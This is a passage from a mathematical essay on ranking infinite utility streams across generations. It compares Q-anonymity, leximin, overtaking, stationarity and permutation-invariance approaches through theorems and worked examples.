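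The axioms also allow more than one ranking. The theorems identify the Q-utilitarian relation as the *least* member of the class of SWRs that satisfy the axioms, meaning that every other SWR in the class agrees with all its rankings. It therefore ranks x at least as high as y exactly when every SWR in the class does. If it leaves two streams unranked, the axioms do not determine how to rank them.

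Banerjee has an example in which they leave open what looks like an easy question:

x = (1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/32, ...)

y = (1, 1, 1/4, 1/4, 1/16, 1/16, ...)

The utilities in x sum to 7/3 and those in y to 8/3, and y has the larger running total at every horizon from 2 on. Yet the Q-utilitarian relation cannot rank them. Three generations have at least 1/2 in x, but only two in y. For utilities of at least 1/4, the count is three in x and four in y, and for at least 1/8, it is five in x and four in y. The stream with the higher count keeps alternating as the threshold falls. Ignoring the first n places does not help, because once the threshold is low enough, this lowers both counts by n. So no rearrangement can make either stream at least as high as the other in every generation from some point on.

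Since no permutation helps, a larger Q would not help either. By Arrow's version of Szpilrajn's theorem, we can add either ranking of x and y to the Q-utilitarian relation and extend the result to a complete order, so some SWRs in the class rank y above x and others rank x above y. An order can therefore satisfy Strong Pareto, Q-Anonymity and Incremental Equity and still rank a stream with a total of 7/3 above one with a total of 8/3. This is a serious gap in the axioms if the aim is to capture utilitarianism, since both totals are finite and ordinary addition is enough to rank the streams.

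### Adding a concern for equality

Kamaga and Kojima's other two theorems replace Incremental Equity with axioms that favour equality. *Pigou–Dalton Equity* requires that a transfer from a better-off generation to a worse-off one make the stream strictly better, as long as the recipient does not end up with more than the donor. For example, moving from (1, 5) to (2, 4) is an improvement. *Hammond Equity* also covers transfers in which some utility is lost. If the worse-off generation gains, the better-off one loses, and their order does not reverse, the stream is strictly better, however much the better-off one loses. So (2, 3) is better than (1, 100) if everyone else's utility is the same.

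These axioms lead to two well-known ways to compare finite lists of utilities. *Leximin* compares the lowest utility in each list, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. The *generalized Lorenz criterion* is stricter. It ranks one list at least as high as another only if its lowest utility is at least as high, the sum of its two lowest is at least as high, and so on up to the total. We can extend either method to infinite streams by using it in place of addition in the Basu–Mitra relation.

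Bossert and colleagues characterized both infinite versions in *Ordering infinite utility streams* (2007). They showed that the complete orders satisfying Strong Pareto, Finite Anonymity and Pigou–Dalton Equity are exactly the extensions of the generalized Lorenz relation. Replacing Pigou–Dalton Equity with Hammond Equity gives the extensions of the leximin relation. Their 2005 working version described the Lorenz extensions in terms of chains of rearrangements, improvements and equalizing transfers.

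In Theorems 1 and 2, Kamaga and Kojima replace Finite Anonymity in these results with the stronger Q-Anonymity. The least relations are then the Q-closures, which they call the *Q-generalized Lorenz criterion* and the *Q-leximin principle*. The table below compares the three equity axioms, each combined with Strong Pareto and Q-Anonymity. In both examples, only two generations are affected.

| Axiom | From (1, 5) to (2, 4) | From (1, 100) to (2, 3) | Least relation |
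|---|---|---|---|
| Pigou–Dalton Equity | Better | Left open | Q-generalized Lorenz (Theorem 1) |
| Hammond Equity | Better | Better | Q-leximin (Theorem 2) |
| Incremental Equity | Equally good | Worse | Q-utilitarian (Theorem 3) |

Hammond Equity implies Pigou–Dalton Equity, but Incremental Equity contradicts both. The Q-leximin principle therefore preserves every ranking given by the Q-generalized Lorenz criterion. The Q-utilitarian relation never reverses one of these rankings, but it turns some strict preferences into ties.

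### An example with all three relations

Let Q be the fixed-step group, and compare

x = (4, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

y = (2, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...).

None of the three original relations ranks this pair. From generation 3 on, x is higher in every odd generation and lower in every even one, so no matter where the comparison starts, each stream is lower than the other in some later generation. Exchanging the utilities of generations 3 and 4 in x, those of generations 5 and 6, and so on gives Px = (4, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). This exchange is a fixed-step permutation with block length 2. Px and y are identical from generation 3 on, so only their first two utilities, (4, 1) and (2, 2), remain to be compared.

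The Q-utilitarian relation ranks x above y because x's pair has the higher total, 5 against 4. The Q-leximin principle ranks y above x because the lowest utility is 2 in y's pair and 1 in x's. The Q-generalized Lorenz criterion cannot rank them, since y has the higher minimum and x the higher total. No other permutation in Q would change this. If the criterion ranked x at least as high as y, the Q-leximin principle would too, and if it ranked y at least as high as x, the Q-utilitarian relation would too, but neither does.

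The disagreement is about whether generation 1 should give up two units so that generation 2 can gain one. Hammond Equity supports this transfer, while Incremental Equity and Strong Pareto together rule it out. Pigou–Dalton Equity does not apply, because half of what generation 1 gives up is lost in the transfer.

The result also depends on Q. Suppose Q instead contains π2, which exchanges generations 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and so on. Since Q contains every finite permutation, we can undo the exchange of 2 and 3 and keep the others. This turns x into (4, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which matches y = (2, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) from generation 4 on. We can then compare (4, 1, 1) with (2, 2, 0). The lowest utilities are 1 and 0, the two lowest sum to 2 in both, and the totals are 6 and 4, so all three relations rank x above y. The Q-leximin ranking therefore reverses when we change the group,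 although the equity axiom is the same.

### How the proof works

All four theorems have essentially the same proof, which shows that the Q-closure is transitive, that it keeps the strict preferences of the original relation, and that any SWR satisfying the axioms must agree with it. The utilitarian case illustrates each part.

1. *The same permutation does not change a comparison.* Suppose that x is at least as good as y under the Basu–Mitra relation because of a comparison up to generation n. A permutation P moves the first n utilities to finitely many places, so we can choose a later horizon that includes all of them. The other places up to that horizon contain utilities from after generation n, where x is nowhere below y. The total for Px is therefore at least as large as that for Py, and Px is nowhere below Py after the horizon.
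2. *The Q-closure is transitive.* Suppose that Px is at least as good as y, and Ry is at least as good as z, where P and R are in Q. By step 1, we can apply R to both sides of the first comparison, so RPx is at least as good as Ry, and hence at least as good as z. Since Q is a group, it contains P followed by R. The Q-closure therefore ranks x at least as high as z.
3. *Strict preferences remain strict.* Suppose that Px is strictly better than y, but some other permutation R in Q makes Ry at least as good as x. By step 1, rearranging Ry by P gives a stream at least as good as Px, which is strictly better than y. So some permutation S in Q turns y into a stream that is strictly better than y itself. This is impossible if every cycle of S is finite, as the next paragraph explains.
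4. *Every SWR satisfying the axioms agrees.* Take an SWR that satisfies Strong Pareto, Q-Anonymity and Incremental Equity. By Proposition 1, it keeps all the verdicts of the Basu–Mitra relation. If the Q-utilitarian relation ranks x strictly above y, there is a permutation P in Q for which Px is strictly better than y under the Basu–Mitra relation, and therefore under the SWR too. By Q-Anonymity, x is as good as Px, so x is strictly better than y. Ties work the same way.

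Step 3 depends on the finite cycles. If Sy is better than y, there is some n after which Sy is nowhere below y. In any cycle of S that lies entirely after n, nobody loses and the total stays the same, so nobody gains either. Only the cycles that include one of the first n generations can change anything. There are at most n of these, all finite, so Sy is y with finitely many utilities rearranged. The Basu–Mitra relation satisfies Finite Anonymity, so Sy and y are equally good, which contradicts the assumption that Sy was better.

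Removing Banerjee's restriction on Q mainly affects this step. A fixed-step permutation has a block length k, so in their March 2008 proof Kamaga and Kojima can choose a horizon at the end of a block and rule out a gain within the later blocks. An arbitrary cyclic permutation may have no such horizon, so in their August 2008 proof they follow the individual cycles instead.

The converse of Theorem 3 is easier to prove. Suppose an SWR has the Q-utilitarian relation as a subrelation. The Basu–Mitra relation is a subrelation of the Q-utilitarian relation, so by Proposition 1, the SWR satisfies Strong Pareto and Incremental Equity. It also satisfies Q-Anonymity, because undoing P turns Px back into x, which makes x and Px equally good under the Q-utilitarian relation.

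The proofs of the other theorems replace Proposition 1 with the matching characterization under Finite Anonymity. Theorems 1 and 2 use the results of Bossert and colleagues, and Theorem 4 uses Basu and Mitra's. The steps about permutations need only three properties of the finite rankings used to build the infinite relation. Each finite ranking must satisfy Strong Pareto and treat rearranged lists as equally good, and adding a generation with the same utility in both lists must not change how the lists compare. Any other method of comparing finite lists that has these properties also has a well-defined Q-closure.

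## What does Q-anonymity cost, and what are the alternatives?

The Q-utilitarian relation leaves some pairs of streams unranked however large Q is, as Banerjee's pair shows. All its complete extensions satisfy Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity, so nobody can describe one.

With the fixed-step group, some pairs of streams remain unranked even when the only utilities are 0 and 1. In Lauwers's example, one stream has 1s in generations 1, 6, 15, 28, ... and the other has them in generations 3, 10, 21, 36, .... Adding Incremental Equity does not help, because it settles conflicts among finitely many generations and these streams conflict in infinitely many. Each 1 in the first stream comes before the corresponding 1 in the second, so the first stream's running total is always level or one ahead. This gives anyone who compares running totals a reason to rank it higher, but that comparison depends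 on the order of the generations.

### Comparing running totals

Two criteria of this kind date from 1965. Under the *catching-up criterion*, x is at least as good as y if, from some horizon on, the running total of x is never below that of y. The stricter *overtaking criterion* ranks x strictly above y only if, from some horizon on, x's running total is always higher, and it ranks them as equal only if the totals are the same at every horizon.

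The running totals of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are equal at every even horizon, so overtaking cannot rank this pair. Catching-up prefers the first stream, while fixed-step anonymity requires indifference. But overtaking and catching-up both rank Banerjee's pair by its totals, which the Q-utilitarian relation cannot do. Combining the comparison of running totals with fixed-step anonymity would be useful.

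Kamaga and Kojima's *On the leximin and utilitarian overtaking criteria with extended anonymity* (2009) shows how far this is possible. Its axioms compare streams cut off at a horizon, with zeros after it. *Strong Consistency* makes x strictly better than y if, from some horizon on, the shortened x is at least as good as the shortened y, and strictly better at infinitely many horizons. No ranking can satisfy this axiom together with Strong Pareto and fixed-step anonymity. The alternating streams tie at every even horizon because they contain equally many 1s, but at every odd horizon the stream that starts with 1 is better because it has one more 1. Strong Consistency therefore makes that stream better overall, while fixed-step anonymity makes the two equally good. The argument doesn't require adding utilities, so it applies to egalitarian rankings too. According to Demichelis and colleagues,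 Tapan Mitra showed in unpublished notes that neither catching-up nor overtaking satisfies any anonymity axiom stronger than Finite Anonymity.

*Weak Consistency* avoids the conflict. It requires ranking x strictly above y only if the shortened x is strictly better at every horizon from some point on, and a tie only if the shortened streams tie at every such horizon. Kamaga and Kojima prove that Strong Pareto, fixed-step anonymity, Partial Translation Scale Invariance and Weak Consistency are compatible, and they identify the least relation that satisfies all four. This relation ranks x at least as high as y if there are fixed-step permutations P and R such that Px is at least as good as Ry under overtaking.

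The Q-closure needs only one permutation, but here we need two, because rearranging both streams in the same way can change an overtaking comparison. Asheim, d’Aspremont and Banerjee (2010), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, compare (3/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) with (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Overtaking ranks the first stream higher. If we exchange generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on in both streams, the stream with the larger total utility alternates from one horizon to the next, so overtaking cannot rank them.

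The combined relation preserves every ranking made by overtaking or by the fixed-step version of the Q-utilitarian relation. It also ranks some pairs that neither of them can, such as

x = (1, 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/9, 1/9, ...)

y = (1, 2/3, 2/3, 2/9, 2/9, 2/27, ...).

The running totals are equal at odd horizons, and x has the larger total at even ones. Once we exchange neighbouring entries in y, x has the larger total at every horizon, so the combined relation ranks x strictly higher. The value of this extra ranking is doubtful, however, because both streams sum to 3 and the difference between their running totals shrinks towards zero. Overtaking has the same defect, since it ranks (1, 0, 0, ...) strictly above (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) although both sum to 1.

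Another way to combine the approaches is to compare running totals only at every k-th horizon, for some k. With k = 2, this method makes (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) equally good, whereas the combined relation leaves them unranked. Kamaga and Kojima show that the two methods give the same relation for leximin. This is because finite lists that tie under leximin are always rearrangements of each other, while lists with equal sums may not be.

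Neither method ranks Lauwers's pair. The stretches in which one stream is ahead and those in which the totals are level both keep getting longer. So for any k, both kinds of stretch eventually contain multiples of k.

### Dropping the first generation

Tjalling Koopmans introduced *stationarity* in 1960. If generation 1 has the same utility in two streams, a stationary ranking orders the streams the same way whether or not we remove generation 1. A planner who applies the same ranking to the remaining generations at every date needs this property to avoid changing plans for no reason.

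Fixed-step anonymity violates it. Asheim and colleagues show this with a pair of streams that tie until one puts a generation with utility 0 in front of both. A small change to their example produces a full reversal. Let

a = (1/2, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)

b = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...).

Exchanging neighbours turns b into (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which a dominates, so a is better. Putting a generation with utility 0 in front of a and b gives (0, 1/2, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), respectively. Exchanging neighbours turns the second stream into (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which matches the first from generation 3 on and has a larger total over the first two generations, 1 against 1/2. Someone who follows the fixed-step version of the Q-utilitarian relation would therefore choose the policy that leads to b, then switch to a once the first generation has passed.

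The planner could avoid the switch by continuing to count generation 1 after it is gone. But then the choice between a and b would depend on when the counting began, which is odd for an impartial ranking.

Demichelis and colleagues explain that if a permutation is harmless under a stationary ranking, the same permutation started one generation later must be harmless too. Starting π1 one generation later gives π2, and no ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto can be indifferent to both. Stationarity therefore rules out the fixed-step group, as well as G2, G4 and the other groups based on powers. It also rules out the group they built from a permutation without checkpoints.

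Some stronger forms of anonymity remain possible. Demichelis and colleagues construct a group of permutations for which the share of checkpoints among the first t dates approaches 1 as t grows. One of these permutations swaps 1 with 2, 4 with 5, 9 with 10, and so on, so every date except the square numbers is a checkpoint. Starting it one generation later adds one checkpoint and moves the rest, but their share still approaches 1. Every permutation in the group leaves infinitely many generations in place, and Demichelis and colleagues suspect that so does every permutation to which a stationary ranking can be indifferent.

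Kamaga and Kojima's 2009 theorems hold for any Q, so they cover this group. The resulting Q-utilitarian relation is also stationary, because the Basu–Mitra relation is stationary and shifting a permutation in the group to start earlier or later gives another permutation in the group. But the relation cannot rank (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), because turning one stream into the other would require moving every generation. A planner who wants stationarity therefore has to give up the comparison that made a stronger anonymity axiom attractive.

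### Rearranging both streams

Goodman and Lederman raise a deeper objection to rankings that depend on the order of generations. If it does not matter when people live, renumbering everybody should not affect which stream is better. And if infinitely many people live in the same generation, there is no natural way to number them. Under their axiom, *Permutation Invariance*, applying the same rearrangement to two streams never changes how they compare, even if it moves infinitely many people.

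Permutation Invariance differs from anonymity, which makes a stream as good as its own rearrangement. A ranking that compares streams only when one dominates the other satisfies Permutation Invariance but not even Finite Anonymity. Overtaking violates Permutation Invariance. In the example with the 3/2, Asheim and colleagues move generation 2 to place 1, each later even generation two places earlier, and every odd generation two places later. The streams become (0, 0, 3/2, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and the overtaking ranking reverses.

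Suppose that two streams each have utility 1 on an infinite set of generations and 0 everywhere else, and that the two sets have no members in common. Goodman and Lederman, building on an argument by the philosopher Amanda Askell, prove that no SWR satisfying both Permutation Invariance and Strong Pareto can rank these streams. For example, such an SWR cannot rank the alternating streams v = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and w = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...).

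1. Suppose that v is strictly better than w. Applying π1 to both streams turns v into w and w into v. By Permutation Invariance, w is then strictly better than v, which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that w cannot be strictly better than v.
2. Suppose instead that they are equally good. Lower generation 1's utility in v to 0, which gives u = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). By Strong Pareto v is better than u, so w is better than u too.
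3. Applying π2 to both streams turns w into u and u into w. By Permutation Invariance, u is then better than w, which contradicts step 2.

We can infer that Permutation Invariance and Strong Pareto are incompatible with every version of Q-Anonymity except Finite Anonymity. Suppose Q contains a permutation that moves infinitely many generations. Its cycles are all finite, so infinitely many of them have at least two members. Give utility 1 to one generation in each of these cycles and 0 to everyone else. The permutation moves each 1 to another generation in the same cycle, so the 1s in the old and new streams occupy infinite sets that do not overlap. Q-Anonymity makes the two streams equally good, but by the theorem they must be unranked. Asheim and colleagues had already listed this conflict for fixed-step permutations.

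The Basu–Mitra relation itself satisfies Permutation Invariance, so the failure comes from taking the Q-closure. Renumbering the generations turns a permutation in Q into one that exchanges different generations, and Q may not contain the new permutation. With a group such as the fixed-step group, the order of time therefore determines which exchanges are harmless, even though the group is supposed to make that order irrelevant.

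### Least and largest relations

Kamaga and Kojima identified the least relation that satisfies their axioms, whereas Goodman and Lederman look for the largest. The largest relation makes every comparison that any relation satisfying the axioms makes, so if it does not rank a pair, none of them can.

When the only utilities are 0 and 1, they find that Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance are enough to determine a largest relation. This relation ranks x at least as high as y if the number of generations that have 1 only in y is finite and no larger than the number that have 1 only in x.

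Their main theorem concerns streams with finitely many different utilities and adds an axiom called *Quasi-Independence*, which says that if x is at least as good as y, averaging each with the same third stream, using the same weights, preserves the ranking. The largest relation is then a utilitarian one that ranks x at least as high as y if the differences x1 − y1, x2 − y2, and so on add up to zero or more, possibly infinity, regardless of the order in which we add them. For these streams, it is the same as the Basu–Mitra relation.

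Quasi-Independence excludes egalitarian rankings. Suppose someone considers (2, 2) at least as good as (4, 1), with everyone else's utility the same. By Permutation Invariance, (2, 2) is also at least as good as (1, 4). By Quasi-Independence, averaging the two comparisons makes (2, 2) at least as good as (5/2, 5/2), which violates Strong Pareto. So this theorem, like Kamaga and Kojima's, gives an egalitarian little reason to become a utilitarian.

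The theorem does show that more comparisons require giving up one of the axioms, and there are good reasons to want more. Suppose one stream gives utility 1 to the first ninety-nine generations of every hundred and 0 to the last, while another gives 0 to the first ninety-nine and 1 to the last. Permutation Invariance and Strong Pareto prevent us from ranking them, because their 1s lie on infinite sets that do not overlap. Fixed-step anonymity lets us move the single 1 in each block of the worse stream to the front, and Strong Pareto then ranks the other stream higher. If we add Quasi-Independence to Permutation Invariance and Strong Pareto, we cannot even rank (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Fixed-step anonymity and Strong Pareto again give that ranking.

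A defender of Permutation Invariance can reply that "ninety-nine in every hundred" has meaning only relative to a numbering, since a different numbering could swap the two groups' proportions. This is convincing for people scattered across an infinite universe with no natural order, but less so for generations, which do come in an order. We can care how common it is to be badly off without giving any weight to whether someone lives early or late.

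Asheim and colleagues extend the Basu–Mitra relation while keeping both stationarity and Permutation Invariance. Under the utilitarian version of their *time-invariant overtaking*, x is at least as good as y if, for some finite set of generations, x's total is at least as large as y's over that set and over every finite set containing it. For example, it ranks (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...) above (−1, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ...) because generation 1 is better off by 2 in the first stream and all later generations together lose at most 1. The Basu–Mitra relation cannot rank this pair because every later generation is worse off in the first stream.

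Time-invariant overtaking also ranks Banerjee's pair correctly. In the table below, "fixed-step utilitarian" means the Q-utilitarian relation for the fixed-step group, and "fixed-step plus overtaking" means Kamaga and Kojima's combined relation.

| Relation | (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | Banerjee's pair | Stationary | Permutation Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu–Mitra utilitarian | Unranked | Unranked | Yes | Yes |
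| Fixed-step utilitarian | Equally good | Unranked | No | No |
| Catching-up | First is better | Larger total is better | Yes | No |
| Overtaking | Unranked | Larger total is better | Yes | No |
| Fixed-step plus overtaking | Equally good | Larger total is better | No | No |
| Time-invariant overtaking | Unranked | Larger total is better | Yes | Yes |

### Giving up transitivity or Strong Pareto

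Adachi and colleagues can accept every cyclic permutation because they do not require indifference to be transitive. In their basic relation, x is strictly better than y only if x dominates y, and the two are equally good only if a cyclic permutation turns one into the other. The conflict between π1 and π2 then becomes a cycle, in which (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) is as good as a second stream, the second is as good as a third, and the third is strictly better than (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Someone with these preferences could trade the third stream for the second, trade the second for (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and then pay to get the third back.

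The relation also fails to make some easy comparisons. It cannot rank (3, 1, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 2, 2, 2, ...), because that requires a rearrangement followed by a dominance comparison, and we cannot combine the two steps without transitivity. Adachi and colleagues also consider *Suzumura consistency*, a condition weaker than transitivity that rules out any cycle containing a strict preference. Under this condition, however, every finite combination of harmless permutations must be cyclic, and the strongest anonymity axioms again come from maximal groups, which nobody can describe.

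If we weaken Strong Pareto instead, we can have a complete ranking that is indifferent to all permutations. Asheim and Zuber (2011), in *A Complete and Strongly Anonymous Leximin Relation on Infinite Streams*, construct one for bounded streams. It compares the worst-off generations first, then the next worst-off, and so on, but if a generation is better off than infinitely many others, it ignores how much better off. This makes some sense for an egalitarian who gives absolute priority to the worst off, since infinitely many people always have a stronger claim than that generation.

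Asheim and Zuber's order ranks (1, 0, 0, ...) as only equally good as (0, 0, 0, ...), so making one generation better off and nobody worse off can fail to improve a stream. The order can also reverse the rankings of incomplete leximin criteria. It ranks (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) above (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...), whereas the leximin version of time-invariant overtaking ranks them the other way round, because only the first stream contains a 0. Asheim and Zuber's ranking seems better here, since utility in the second stream falls towards 0 for later generations.

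In October 2026, Ram Sewak Dubey and Giorgio Laguzzi went further and constructed a social welfare function (SWF). *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* replaces Strong Pareto with an axiom that requires one stream to be ranked strictly above another only if no generation is worse off and all but finitely many are better off. They prove that an SWF can satisfy this axiom and Finite Anonymity if and only if the set of possible utilities contains no copy of the integers, meaning no sequence that rises forever in one direction and falls forever in the other. When such an SWF exists, they can construct one that is stationary and indifferent to all permutations.

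The condition allows the utilities 1, 2, 3, ..., but not the full set of numbers between 0 and 1, which includes the sequence ..., 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, .... With such a sequence, a shift along an endless chain can benefit every generation, so full anonymity could not hold.

For the utilities 1, 2, 3, ..., their function first counts the generations at level 1, and fewer is better. If the counts are equal, it moves on to level 2, and so on, but it stops at the first level that occurs infinitely often. It therefore ranks all streams with infinitely many generations at level 1 as equally good. A stream in which ninety-nine of every hundred generations have utility 2 and the rest have utility 1 gets the same value as one with these proportions reversed.
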